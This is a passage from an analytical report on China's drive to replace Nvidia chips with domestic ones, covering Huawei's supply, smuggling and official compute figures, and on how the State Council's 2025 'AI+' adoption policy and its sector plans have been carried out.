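The next day Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-class chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### What the state does and what it leaves to companies

China's leadership wants the new whole-nation system to supply the technology that the United States withholds. For AI chips, the state steers demand, funding and electricity, while companies design and build the chips, led by Huawei, which is formally a private firm.

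Government purchasing is the most direct way to create demand. In December 2024 the Ministry of Finance proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic goods, and the State Council's general office adopted it, effective January 2026. Officials comparing bids deduct a fifth from the price of a domestic product, so a Chinese-made server at 1.2 million yuan counts as 960,000 and beats a foreign-made one at a million. "Domestic" refers to where a product is made, so a foreign company that manufactures in China can qualify. The preference applies only to government buyers, so it does not affect what private companies such as ByteDance install.

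Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese officials had told new data centre projects with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

Private operators instead have a financial incentive to use domestic chips. Chinese AI chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and internet companies complained about the bills. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have many data centres and cheap energy, responded with subsidies that cut power costs by up to half for large centres using domestic chips, according to the Financial Times in November 2025. Centres that run on Nvidia chips do not qualify. The subsidies make less efficient chips affordable to run, but the extra electricity must still be generated, and the subsidies do not help laboratories that are short of chips.

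The national AI fund totals 60 billion yuan, or about $9 billion, according to Yicai's *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署* (2026). That is only roughly a quarter of the list price of one set of orders for Nvidia graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly placed in 2026. Yu Xiaohui, a vice-minister at MIIT, wants the fund to attract private capital. Bank credit probably matters more. Triolo writes that loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 per cent.

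The state also tries to get more out of the chips it has. Its national computing network links data centres so that operators can send work to wherever capacity is idle. Officials describe the layout as "8+10+3": eight national hubs, ten clusters of data centres and three areas where computing and electricity are planned together. Engineers had laid more than 70 high-capacity links around the hubs by mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

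Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, sees this as a response to the chip controls. Many local governments had built data centres without regard to demand, and state-owned companies and government agencies preferred to keep their own servers. A state-backed institute puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Thousands of small installations compete for the same scarce chips, and none can use them as intensively as Alibaba or Huawei could in a large cloud. Schaefer argues that the state can fix this waste far more easily than it can speed up engineering work.

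In the five-year plan, the leadership also calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, foundational software and four other fields. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* found no definition of those measures in the plan, so it looked for one in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party's training school for officials. An article there cited American and European chip laws as examples of governments using legislation, large subsidies and local-production requirements to compete. Trivium took this to mean that officials may move faster and use a wider range of tools than before. But it found no call for a sweeping drive to replace foreign technology with domestic products, or for huge new subsidy programmes, in the documents from that month's legislative session.

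Ben Murphy of CSET, another contributor to the forum, notes that the plan gives leading firms "greater autonomy" over technical routes, partners and spending in state-funded research projects, and a larger role in national decisions about technology. But firms have less freedom to buy chips. Alibaba, for example, needs official approval to import the processors it would choose for training its models.

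### What Huawei and its rivals can supply

The policy has succeeded in shifting sales toward Chinese chips. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that the company's Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei conceded that reliable figures for Nvidia's share are hard to find, but there is little doubt that the market is moving toward Chinese suppliers. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that analysts expect Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon to keep gaining share. Part of the gain is due to Beijing keeping out Nvidia, their main competitor.

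The technology is improving too. Huawei plans to start selling the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, and it promises to double computing power with each generation. At its annual conference in September 2026, it split the 960 into two parts and brought the training version forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and its SuperPod design will soon link up to 100,000 Ascends in one cluster. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, argues that packaging, networking and software are narrowing the "effective gap" with Nvidia even though Huawei's individual chips remain behind.

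Huawei has acknowledged that it cannot make enough AI chips. It recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, citing a shortage of components. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which it will use to run its models rather than train them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei had to use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. As Chinese memory production grows, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips becomes the main constraint, and Epoch expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

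Smuggling covers part of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the combined peak speed of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its median estimate is 660,000, about as much computing power as the American laboratory xAI had at the time and roughly a third of China's total. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would have provided most of China's AI computing power.

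That wide range shows that the estimates are very uncertain, but trade records are consistent with a large flow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

### How much computing power China has

Officials measure "intelligent computing capacity", meaning capacity suited to AI, in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (a billion billion) calculations per second.

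| Date | Official figure | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 EFLOPS | Part of a national total of 280 |
| March 2025 | 748 EFLOPS | Apparently on a new counting basis |
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | Counted at 16-bit precision |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | |
| September 2026 | 2,592 EFLOPS | Up 146 per cent in a year |

The first row, from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), does not belong in the same series as the others, because the difference would require building eight times the country's existing capacity in three months, which is impossible. The figures probably differ because they assume different levels of numerical precision. A chip can do far more calculations per second with short, approximate numbers than with long, exact ones, and AI mostly needs the short kind. The June 2025 figure uses 16-bit numbers, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). The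 Top500 ranking of supercomputers uses a more demanding standard, so comparing the Chinese total with it can make China's capacity look thousands of times larger than it is.

China's AI computing capacity has grown very fast since mid-2025. The latest figure, 2,592 EFLOPS, comes from an MIIT official quoted in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). It is nearly the 2,782 EFLOPS that the research firm IDC had projected for 2028. MIIT wants capacity to grow more than fivefold between 2025 and 2030.

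An H100 performs about a quadrillion 16-bit calculations per second, so 2,592 EFLOPS would equal about 2.6 million H100s on paper. The official total adds together chips of every age and make across the country, including many that serve hospitals, banks and chatbots, so it doesn't show how much computing power China could use to train one model. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of compatible chips that constantly exchange data at high speed, usually on one site.

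It also counts peak speed, but how much of that speed a program can use depends largely on memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives this caution about all such measures. Chinese chips are weakest in these areas. In June 2026, equipment filled only 71.4 per cent of the rack space in the country's computing facilities, according to Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026).

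Outside estimates put China far behind the United States in computing power. In late 2025 Tao cited Epoch AI figures that gave the United States about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent, and an estimate from the think tank RAND that the American lead in high-performance clusters could be tenfold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, a newer count based on sales of leading chips, puts Chinese companies' share of the total at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. That was less than the share of any one of the largest American cloud companies, and it had been falling.

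That count leaves out smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points at Epoch's median estimate. It also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, because it measures ownership. Even so, a country can more than double its capacity in a year and still lose ground if others build faster. The gap is unlikely to have closed in 2026, given Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's.

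### Does forced substitution pay?

Keeping out American chips almost certainly slows Chinese AI now. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, with more memory. If the Hong Kong stockpile really holds 600,000 H200s, it equals nearly a third of the AI compute that Epoch's estimates imply China had at the end of 2025. Rising prices are further evidence of the slowdown. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

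ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that American rules allow, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. They probably would not have done so if Huawei could meet their needs.

Chinese models have nonetheless stayed competitive, but the laboratories relied on a lot of Nvidia hardware, some of it smuggled or in other countries. Their record is weak evidence of how they would fare on Chinese chips alone. That question will become more pressing if officials enforce the November rule on overseas data centres well.

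The best argument for the policy is that American supply is unreliable. Washington allowed sales of the H20 to China, stopped them and allowed them again. It then permitted sales of the H200, but Nvidia stopped shipping it within a year. A company that had planned its next two years around the H200 would now have to start again. Members of Congress also want to press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their restrictions on equipment for Chinese chipmakers. It is therefore reasonable to pay more for a worse chip from a supplier that no foreign government can cut off. Chip platforms also improve through use, because customers find faults and write software that later customers can adopt. A chipmaker that can count on future orders also has a reason to invest in factories and memory years in advance.

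Huawei already sells everything it can make, so it would lose few sales this year if China let in more H200s. Keeping them out mainly leaves Chinese companies with less compute. The shortage is in memory and manufacturing, and Trivium points out that policymakers have to wait for SMIC and the memory maker CXMT to make progress there. An import ban does little to speed up either company.

Defenders of Beijing's policy could reply that the danger is a few years away. If laboratories fill their data centres with H200s now, their engineers will keep writing software for CUDA, and Huawei will struggle to win them over once it has enough chips to supply them. This is a fair point, and it supports the compromise officials reportedly offered in July, with some Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference. It is less convincing as a defence of what happened next, because known deliveries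 of around 10,000 chips each to several companies are well below a quota of nearly 200,000.

The policy's most likely benefit is protection against losing access to foreign chips. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will still be years behind Nvidia in 2030 even if it meets its own targets, but China would by then have a domestic industry able to run its AI services through a complete cut-off. The policy makes sense for a government that expects a long rivalry, but it would be strange for leaders who believed the next two years would decide a race to AGI, because they would be leaving hundreds of thousands of good training chips in storage during that time. They may have assumed that their laboratories could keep renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If the November rule ends those rentals and Beijing still refuses to release the stockpile, that assumption will no longer explain the refusal.

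## The August 2025 AI+ policy: what the State Council ordered

On 31 July 2025 the State Council approved a policy for using AI across the economy, according to SESEC's *China Approves “AI +” Action Plan to Drive Industrial Integration* (2025). The government published the text, dated 21 August, on 26 August as Document No. 11 of 2025. The State Council (2025) addressed these *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* to every province and ministry and told the NDRC to coordinate the work.

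An NDRC official said people disagreed about what AI was for, suppliers' products did not match customers' needs, and projects ran into trouble at the "last mile" before real use, according to Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025). The State Council set no budget for solving these problems. It left the detail to sector plans, and within days the NDRC issued a roadmap warning against "disorderly competition", as Zhu reported in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap*.

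### What AI+ took from Internet+

The drafters had a template in the Internet+ policy (State Council, 2015), which had much the same structure, with overall aims, dated goals and a list of areas. AI came last on that list, after fields such as farming, logistics and e-commerce, according to China Law & Practice's *State Council, Guiding Opinions for Actively Enhancing "Internet+" Actions* (2015).

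In 2015 officials complained that traditional companies did not know how to use the internet, that internet companies did not understand traditional industries, and that too few people knew both. Economic Daily's *Promoting the Steady and Sustained Development of the “AI Plus” Initiative* (2025) made nearly identical complaints about AI.

In the 2025 policy, the State Council named only the NDRC, so the text does not show who would answer for a missed target. Its 2015 policy put named ministries in charge of each area, with the first ministry listed for each in the lead.

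Zhou Min, a deputy director of the State Information Center, explained the difference between Internet+ and AI+ in an essay that the NDRC's high-tech department published on the same day as the policy. Zhou wrote that the essence of Internet+ was "connection", while that of AI+ is "empowerment", in which machines analyse and decide for themselves. *Reflections on 石英, 智能社会”研究三题* (Backer, 2025) reprints the essay in full. Geopolitechs illustrates connection with the delivery app Meituan, which linked diners, restaurants and riders but did not change the food itself.

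The contrast is slightly oversimplified, but officials do face the difficulty of improving AI while they spread it, because the models still make mistakes. Internet+ spread a technology that already worked well enough for everyday uses such as ordering food.

### Productive forces and relations of production

The State Council wants AI to bring "revolutionary leaps" in productive forces and "profound transformations" in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, productive forces are the workers, tools and knowledge a society uses to make things. Relations of production cover who owns the means of production, who directs the work and how people divide the results. According to the theory, a large enough change in the forces eventually compels a change in the relations, so the claim implies that AI is as significant as the steam engine.

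Officials and scholars have interpreted the second half of the claim differently. Zhou treats it as a call for institutions that keep AI from making development more uneven and spread the gains to everyone. China Electronics News (2025) places the change in the policy's final stage, when new relations of production will have formed to match "intelligent" productive forces. The sociologist Shi Ying goes furthest. In a *Guangming Daily* essay that Backer also reprints, Shi expects AI to create the conditions for material abundance, make distribution according to need possible, and so bear out Marx's prediction of communism.

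The measures are much more modest than the policy's grand language. The State Council orders no change in who owns AI companies and no new tax or income scheme. It comes closest by encouraging payments to people who supply data, based on how much value the data adds, and by suggesting new ways to organise work between people and machines. It also supports stock options for AI staff, which have little to do with Marxism. The State Council probably uses the grand language mainly to tell officials that AI is important enough to justify changing rules and institutions.

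### The three stages

| By | What the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Broad and deep integration of AI with six areas; a penetration rate (普及率) above 70 per cent for new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications; rapid growth in the core industries of the "intelligent economy" |
| 2030 | A penetration rate above 90 per cent; the intelligent economy becomes a major source of growth |
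| 2035 | A new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society", in support of China's wider modernisation goals |

The two percentages, which measure how widely people use the technology, are the only numerical targets in the policy. The 2017 AI plan also had three steps, but it measured progress by the size of the AI industry in yuan. The change is good evidence that the State Council had become more interested in diffusion.

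### The six areas

The State Council divides the work into six areas. Each contains several orders, and the table gives one from each.

| Area | One measure |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Build high-quality scientific datasets and open them for sharing |
| Industry | Use AI at every stage of industrial work, from design and pilot testing to production and service |
| Consumption | Develop cars, phones, computers, robots, home devices and wearables with AI built in |
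| Public wellbeing | Explore a high-quality health assistant that every resident can use |
| Governance | Use AI in bidding for public contracts and in supervising the bids |
| Global cooperation | Help Global South countries build AI capacity, including through cooperation on compute, data and talent |

The State Council also asks for AI in philosophy research, crop breeding, carbon markets and policing, and for apps that offer companionship. Pu Songtao, who directs a research centre on future industries, told Economic Information Daily that large-scale use would probably come first in household consumption, through information services, and in industry, through industrial robots.

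In the AI+ policy, the State Council uses "orderly" mainly to urge caution where mistakes could harm patients or people who depend on government services. It says to promote AI in medical diagnosis "in an orderly fashion" and asks for "safe, steady, and orderly" progress in government services. By contrast, it mostly says "accelerate" (加快) for factories, farms and the service sector, and it uses the same word for public tenders and for identifying and handling information online.

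### Why officials expect applications to improve the technology

The policy rests on a theory that use and invention feed each other. The State Council meeting in July called this a virtuous cycle, in which "innovation drives application" and application fuels innovation, according to SESEC. Zhou calls it a spiral and Economic Daily a flywheel. It works roughly like this:

1. Governments and companies open up real tasks to AI, which Chinese officials call "application scenarios".
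2. The work produces data, and paying customers give developers a reason to invest.
3. Developers use the data and money to improve their models.
4. Better models can handle tasks that were too difficult or too expensive before, which opens up further uses.

Suppose a textile mill uses a vision model to find flaws in cloth. Its inspectors correct the model's errors, and each correction becomes a labelled example for training the next version. If that version works in dimmer light and on more fabrics, other mills may buy it, and their corrections improve it again.

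Economic Daily expects the process to start in industries that already have plenty of data. Internet companies went first, using large models in search, shopping and programming. Finance, healthcare and transport come next, followed by manufacturing and energy, where the physical processes are more complicated.

### What the loop depends on

Alongside the six areas, the State Council lists eight supports: basic model capabilities, data, compute, the conditions for developing applications, open source, talent, policy and law, and security. Several address points where the loop could fail.

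Data has to reach the people who train models, but hospitals and factories often have good reasons to keep their records to themselves. The State Council therefore calls for clearer property rights in data, payment for those who supply it, and the lawful release of copyrighted material from publicly funded projects. It also orders national "pilot bases" for AI applications, which Zhou describes as places where leading firms, AI companies and research institutes pool an industry's data and reduce the cost of trials.

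Even shared data may not improve models in general. Pictures of flawed cloth help train other cloth-inspection systems but will not teach a language model to reason. The theory looks stronger for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, because records of which attempts succeeded can be useful for training. Science and Technology Daily's *Promoting the Effective Implementation of the “AI Plus” Initiative* (2025) says demand for high-quality data is rising quickly, partly because of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

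Compute is a harder problem. Serving more users takes more chips, and a company short of chips may have to divert them from training its next model. Wider use could then slow the improvement the theory predicts. Economic Daily lists insufficient computing power first among the obstacles to AI+, and Science and Technology Daily adds that the country's computing resources are scattered. The State Council calls for better AI chips, very large computing clusters and a more closely connected national network, so AI+ depends on the self-reliance drive.

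The theory also assumes that customers want the products. Officials at the July meeting wanted government departments and state-owned firms to lead by opening up uses for AI. This can give a developer its first customers, but a state firm that installs a model to please its ministry may not use it much. The installation then produces little data and a misleading sign of demand. Economic Daily warns companies against following the trend blindly, and reports that suppliers often misunderstand their customers' work and deliver systems with unstable results.

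To deal with this, the State Council wants to reward organisations that open up good uses for AI, and it wants rules that tolerate failed trials. It encourages companies to sell models and agents as services so that customers don't have to build their own. To develop talent, it calls for AI teaching at every stage of education. For finance, it calls for government purchasing and "patient capital", meaning money from investors who will wait years for a return. These measures are sensible, but none guarantees that a factory will earn back what it spends on AI.

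### What the 70 and 90 per cent could mean

The State Council's policy names the adoption rate without defining it. The rate is a percentage, but the policy does not specify the denominator, which could be people, households, companies or devices. Science and Technology Daily nevertheless claims that the policy "explicitly defines key indicators", including the adoption rate.

The Chinese original sets the target for "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" (新一代智能终端、智能体等应用). CSET's translation leaves out "and other applications", which makes the target look narrower than it is. The section on consumption gives examples of the terminals: connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables. It does not explain how AI must work in a phone for the phone to count toward the target, or how often someone must use an agent.

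Chinese commentators interpreted the targets differently. Geopolitechs took the first target to mean that AI would be a daily necessity for more than 70 per cent of people in China. *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”* (2025), from the Chinese technology outlet Synced, took 90 per cent to mean nearly every industry and organisation, and most individual users. It argued that the rise from 70 to 90 per cent would come naturally, because the length of the tasks agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. But that trend measures what agents can do, and people may be much slower to use them.

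A government plan for 5G, the mobile network standard, defines its targets precisely. For individual users, the goal is 85 per cent, measured as 5G phone subscribers divided by the national population. The plan also aims for 45 per cent of large and medium industrial firms to use 5G in their operations. It calls the first figure a 普及率, the term in the AI+ policy, and the second a 渗透率. This is a small clue that the AI+ drafters were thinking of people rather than firms, though they could have used the word loosely.

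If they did mean people, the second target is very ambitious. Zhou put China's internet users at 1.123 billion in 2025, or 79.7 per cent of the population. Ninety per cent would be about 1.27 billion, so more people would have to use AI by 2030 than used the internet in 2025.

Counting devices could make the targets much easier to meet. If any new phone with a built-in assistant qualifies, people replacing their old phones would produce most of the required increase, even if they never used the assistant. For companies, however, the Chinese Academy of Engineering reported in August 2026 that AI adoption had passed 30 per cent among manufacturers above an official size threshold, less than half of the 2027 target.

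Local governments adopted the numbers anyway. In December 2025 Chongqing's AI+ action plan set targets of over 70 per cent by 2026 and over 80 per cent by 2027, well ahead of the national schedule. The city's later plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (Chongqing Municipal People's Government, 2026), repeats the national goal for 2030, but its table of indicators has only a dash for 2025. The table marks the target as "expected", while the limit on illegal or harmful information in training data and the minimum pass rate for model output are binding. The city is still planning a system to monitor key AI indicators.

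State media have softened the national target in a similar way. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) described the 2027 figure as "expected", and China Electronics News called it an optimistic estimate. The percentages are best understood as a signal to move fast. Unless officials settle on a definition before they announce the results, they can choose a measure that shows success.

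### Jobs and safety

The State Council accepts that AI will affect employment. It wants AI to create new jobs, assist people in existing ones, and be used for dangerous work and hard-to-fill positions. It also calls for training, assessments of AI's risk to jobs, and more support for innovation that is likely to create work. But it offers no estimate of job losses and no new income support for people who lose their jobs. It also encourages combining staffed and unstaffed services, so officials could promote the job losses they are supposed to reduce.

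On safety, the State Council names three technical problems: models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, false output ("hallucinations") and discrimination by algorithms. It repeats Xi's April call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and asks for laws on AI's "healthy development" without naming one or setting a date. It says regulators should be "inclusive and prudent" and apply stricter rules to riskier uses. These measures suit a policy about applications, and the text does not discuss people losing control of an AI system or criminals using one to build weapons. Its general call to assess and respond to risks could cover both.

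### Basic research, open source and the absence of AGI

AI+ includes frontier research as well as adoption. The State Council orders work on basic theory, new model architectures and "multi-path" exploration, which means that researchers should pursue more than one approach. It wants models that can handle more complex tasks, along with better ways to test them. It also asks for cheaper ways to train and run models, a priority for a country short of advanced chips.

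Open source, in which developers publish their models or code for others to use and adapt, has its own section in the policy. The State Council wants universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and to recognise it when they evaluate staff. It also wants Chinese projects to gain influence abroad. This fits the theory of AI+, because a small company can adapt a free model without paying to train one, and outside developers can improve it. Synced reported that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed 33 major open models from Chinese companies in its results for July 2025. Science and Technology Daily judged that these models had largely caught up with foreign ones, but that China's open-source communities still had fewer developers and less influence. The State Council sets no limit on how capable an openly published model can be.

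The Chinese text does not use the term 通用人工智能, which can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, and it does not mention superintelligence. Even so, a laboratory pursuing AGI could find support for much of its work in the orders on architectures, complex tasks, large clusters and AI's "uncharted territories". Economic Daily went further in an official commentary on the policy, writing that AI was "entering the early stages of general intelligence".

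Chongqing went further in its 2026 plan, whose first task is to strengthen a municipal institute for general AI. The institute is to work on systems that generalise across fields, learn and evolve by themselves, and make decisions based on values. The city wants to use the results in hospitals, schools, transport and emergency services. The plan also follows other national plans and the city's own five-year plan, so AI+ does not fully explain this ambition. But Chongqing's officials evidently did not avoid general AI just because the State Council had not mentioned it.

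Some Western analysts argue that AI+ is itself part of a strategy for reaching AGI. They can cite the research orders in the text, but it does not state AGI as a goal. That omission is weak evidence that China has no AGI programme, because a public instruction to every province and ministry about using AI would be an odd place to announce one.

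## How the AI+ policy has been carried out, and what the adoption figures show

The State Council left the details of AI+ to the ministries, and the first sector plan was ready nine days after the policy appeared. On 4 September 2025 the NDRC and the National Energy Administration completed *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), which is addressed to every province and the relevant central state-owned companies. Ministries issued plans for manufacturing, education and software over the following year.

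| Plan | Issued by | Main numerical targets | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, September 2025 | NDRC and National Energy Administration | By 2027: at least five specialised large models and ten demonstration projects; 100 technical standards; work on 100 typical uses | Demonstration projects, research platforms, standards |
| Manufacturing, December 2025 | MIIT and seven other bodies | By 2027: three to five general-purpose models in deep use; 1,000 industrial agents; 100 datasets; 500 typical uses; 1,000 benchmark companies | Pilot bases, vouchers, state firms as early users |
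| Education, April 2026 | Ministry of Education and four other bodies | None among the overall goals for 2030 | National compute platform, a pilot base, teacher training |
| Software, September 2026 | MIIT | By 2028: AI coding tools at more than 20,000 major software companies; 100 benchmark agent applications; at least five open-source projects | Coding tools and development platforms |

The energy plan is the closest to everyday engineering. Wind and solar output changes with the weather, so the NDRC wants models that forecast it more precisely and in finer detail. The plan also lists AI for checking dams, running remote power stations and adjusting hydrogen production to the available electricity. Most of these jobs need a system that does one thing reliably, so a more capable chatbot would not help much.

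The manufacturing plan has the longest list of numbers. CSET, which translated it, highlighted its emphasis on agents, which MIIT wants in machine tools and industrial robots as well as in offices. MIIT also calls for frontier research, with laboratories exploring brain-inspired intelligence and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will behave.

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) calls for AI courses at every stage of schooling and for AI help with preparing lessons, marking and supervising exams. It also calls for large models for "ideological and political education", a use that has more to do with the Party's authority than with economic growth. The state will organise the development of education models itself, partly to avoid "low-level redundant development" by schools and localities.

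Of the four plans, only MIIT's software plan, summarised in *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026), has a headline target for the number of companies using a product. The other targets mostly count what suppliers make or what officials select as examples. MIIT could certify 1,000 industrial agents that few factories use. A company could also count toward the software target by buying a coding tool that its programmers don't use. None of the headline targets concerns output per worker, costs or profits.

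### State firms, pilot bases and vouchers

The central government owns the companies that run China's power grids and phone networks, along with much of its heavy industry, so it can tell them to try AI before there is much commercial demand. SASAC, which supervises these companies, has published about 100 benchmark uses of AI in 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026). The companies have gathered more than 1,000 datasets through groups for energy, transport, low-carbon development and finance, and have built over 100 industry-specific models.

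State firms are also supposed to give outside developers access. By July 2026 the NDRC had pushed them to open more than 1,000 tasks to AI, according to *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (朱 and 张, 2026).

Officials intend the national pilot bases (中试基地) to help turn laboratory prototypes into products that work in ordinary factories. The Chinese term refers to the middle stage of industrial testing, before mass production. Companies supply real problems, the base brings together computing power, models and data, and engineers test a system under working conditions. A system that works can then become a standard for others.

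The NDRC counted more than 30 of these bases in July 2026, and Xinhua gave the same figure in December. One is in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province, where Inspur Yunzhou, an industrial internet company, is building a base for industrial software used in design, production control and business management. Such software is often hard to use and poorly suited to the factories that buy it. The base's technical lead, Shang Guangyong, plans 20 demonstration uses. Shandong also has its own manufacturing plan, which covers six stages of production and 18 types of high-value use, according to Economic Information Daily.

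A company like Inspur Yunzhou is a sensible choice to run a base because it knows the market, but it presumably also has an interest in recommending solutions it can sell. The usefulness of the bases will depend on whether factories outside the 20 demonstrations adopt the results, and officials have not published figures on that.

Vouchers are the most direct help for small companies. In the manufacturing plan, MIIT encourages local governments to issue "compute vouchers", which companies can put towards computing power, and "model vouchers", which they can put towards access to a model. The plan doesn't set the vouchers' value, so the help a company gets depends on its local government's budget. Vouchers also make adoption figures harder to interpret, because a workshop that tries a model only because a voucher helps pay for it may count as a user. Officials will learn whether the workshop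 found the model worthwhile only when the voucher runs out.

### From a national text to a steel furnace

The steel industry is a fairly complete example of how an instruction reaches a workplace. In August 2025 the State Council asked for AI at every stage of industrial work. Four months later MIIT made more specific requests for production, calling for AI control of core industrial processes, quality inspection by machine vision, and predictive maintenance. In predictive maintenance, a model uses readings such as vibration and temperature to warn that a machine is likely to fail.

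SASAC then produced its list of benchmark uses for state firms. Dai Xi, the head of its planning bureau, cited an AI furnace controller at China Baowu, the world's largest steelmaker. The system manages raw material mixing, steelmaking, and the removal of molten metal and slag. Science and Technology Daily reports economic gains of tens of millions of yuan a year.

That benefit is small for a company of Baowu's size. Dai did not say what the controller cost to build and run, or how many furnaces use it, so the return on the investment cannot be calculated. The figure also comes from the company's owner, which has an interest in showing that its programme works.

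Steelmaking is a favourable case for AI because a steelworks repeats similar operations many times a day, already measures most of them, and produces so much that a small saving per tonne adds up. A workshop that makes short runs of many different parts has less data on each part and less to gain from a model that fits only one. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, says the main obstacles to wide use in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost, rather than the large models themselves.

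Quality inspection and predictive maintenance may spread more easily, because many kinds of factory need them. Pan Helin, an economist on an MIIT advisory committee, puts both among the first uses China should pursue, in National Business Daily's *再提“人工智能+”！* (2026). The NDRC said at a November press conference that more than 10,000 "advanced-level" smart factories widely use AI for inspection, production monitoring and fault diagnosis. It put the total number of smart factories at over 56,000, according to National Business Daily's *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026). The total presumably includes lower grades, in which AI may do much less. Neither count comes with figures for savings or defect rates.

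### The October 2026 stocktaking

Fourteen months after the AI+ policy was issued, China's leaders reviewed it in a series of documents and meetings. On 9 October state media published the Central Committee and State Council's *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026). "New quality productive forces" (新质生产力) is Xi's term for growth that comes from advanced technology and higher efficiency. One of the document's 19 measures is to "fully implement" AI+. The Central Committee has now endorsed the initiative alongside the State Council, so it carries more political weight than it did in 2025.

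The paragraph on AI+ mostly confirms existing policy. It covers traditional industries, intelligent devices, basic theory, compute, data and pilot bases, and ends with the familiar call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It leaves out the 70 and 90 per cent adoption targets. Elsewhere, the *Opinions* sets out some practical measures for spreading technology. It calls for officials to judge state research projects partly by how people use the results, and for universities to let small companies use an invention first and pay for it later.

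In the opening section, the leadership treats a large rise in total factor productivity as the core sign of success. Total factor productivity is the part of growth that comes from using labour and capital better rather than using more of them. Raising it is a much more demanding test than increasing the number of AI users, because a factory can install AI without producing more.

An NDRC official explained that the document was also meant to correct blind investment and the neglect of traditional industry. The official called the commercial use of AI at scale a long-term and complex undertaking, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *全面实施“人工智能+”！* (2026). This suggests that the government does not expect the contest to be over in a year or two, but the remark was about AI across the economy and is weak evidence of official views on the frontier laboratories.

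On 15 October MIIT released its list of high-value uses, with more than 1,000 entries in 20 sectors, including steel, petrochemicals, cars and consumer electronics. Research institutes and companies had drawn them from working production lines. Wei Liang, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, said the list sorts uses into three grades:

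- uses that run stably and that other companies can copy;
- uses that have finished a pilot and need wider application;
- uses that still face unsolved technical problems.

The grades are probably the most useful part, because a factory manager can see whether a supplier's product already works elsewhere or is still an experiment. In China National Radio's *工信部：推动“人工智能+制造”赋能新型工业化* (2026), experts said that some companies were following the trend blindly, that projects duplicated one another, and that successful ones were hard to transfer. MIIT hopes the list will reduce all three problems. The ministry had also held nearly 30 events for suppliers and customers, and says more than 5,000 companies found matches through them.

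The next day Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting where ministers heard a progress report on AI+. They wanted practical uses to drive innovation, and called for a better fit between supply and demand, more joint research and more pilot testing, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). These requests largely correspond to the difficulties the NDRC had described when the policy came out. The readout gives no adoption figures.

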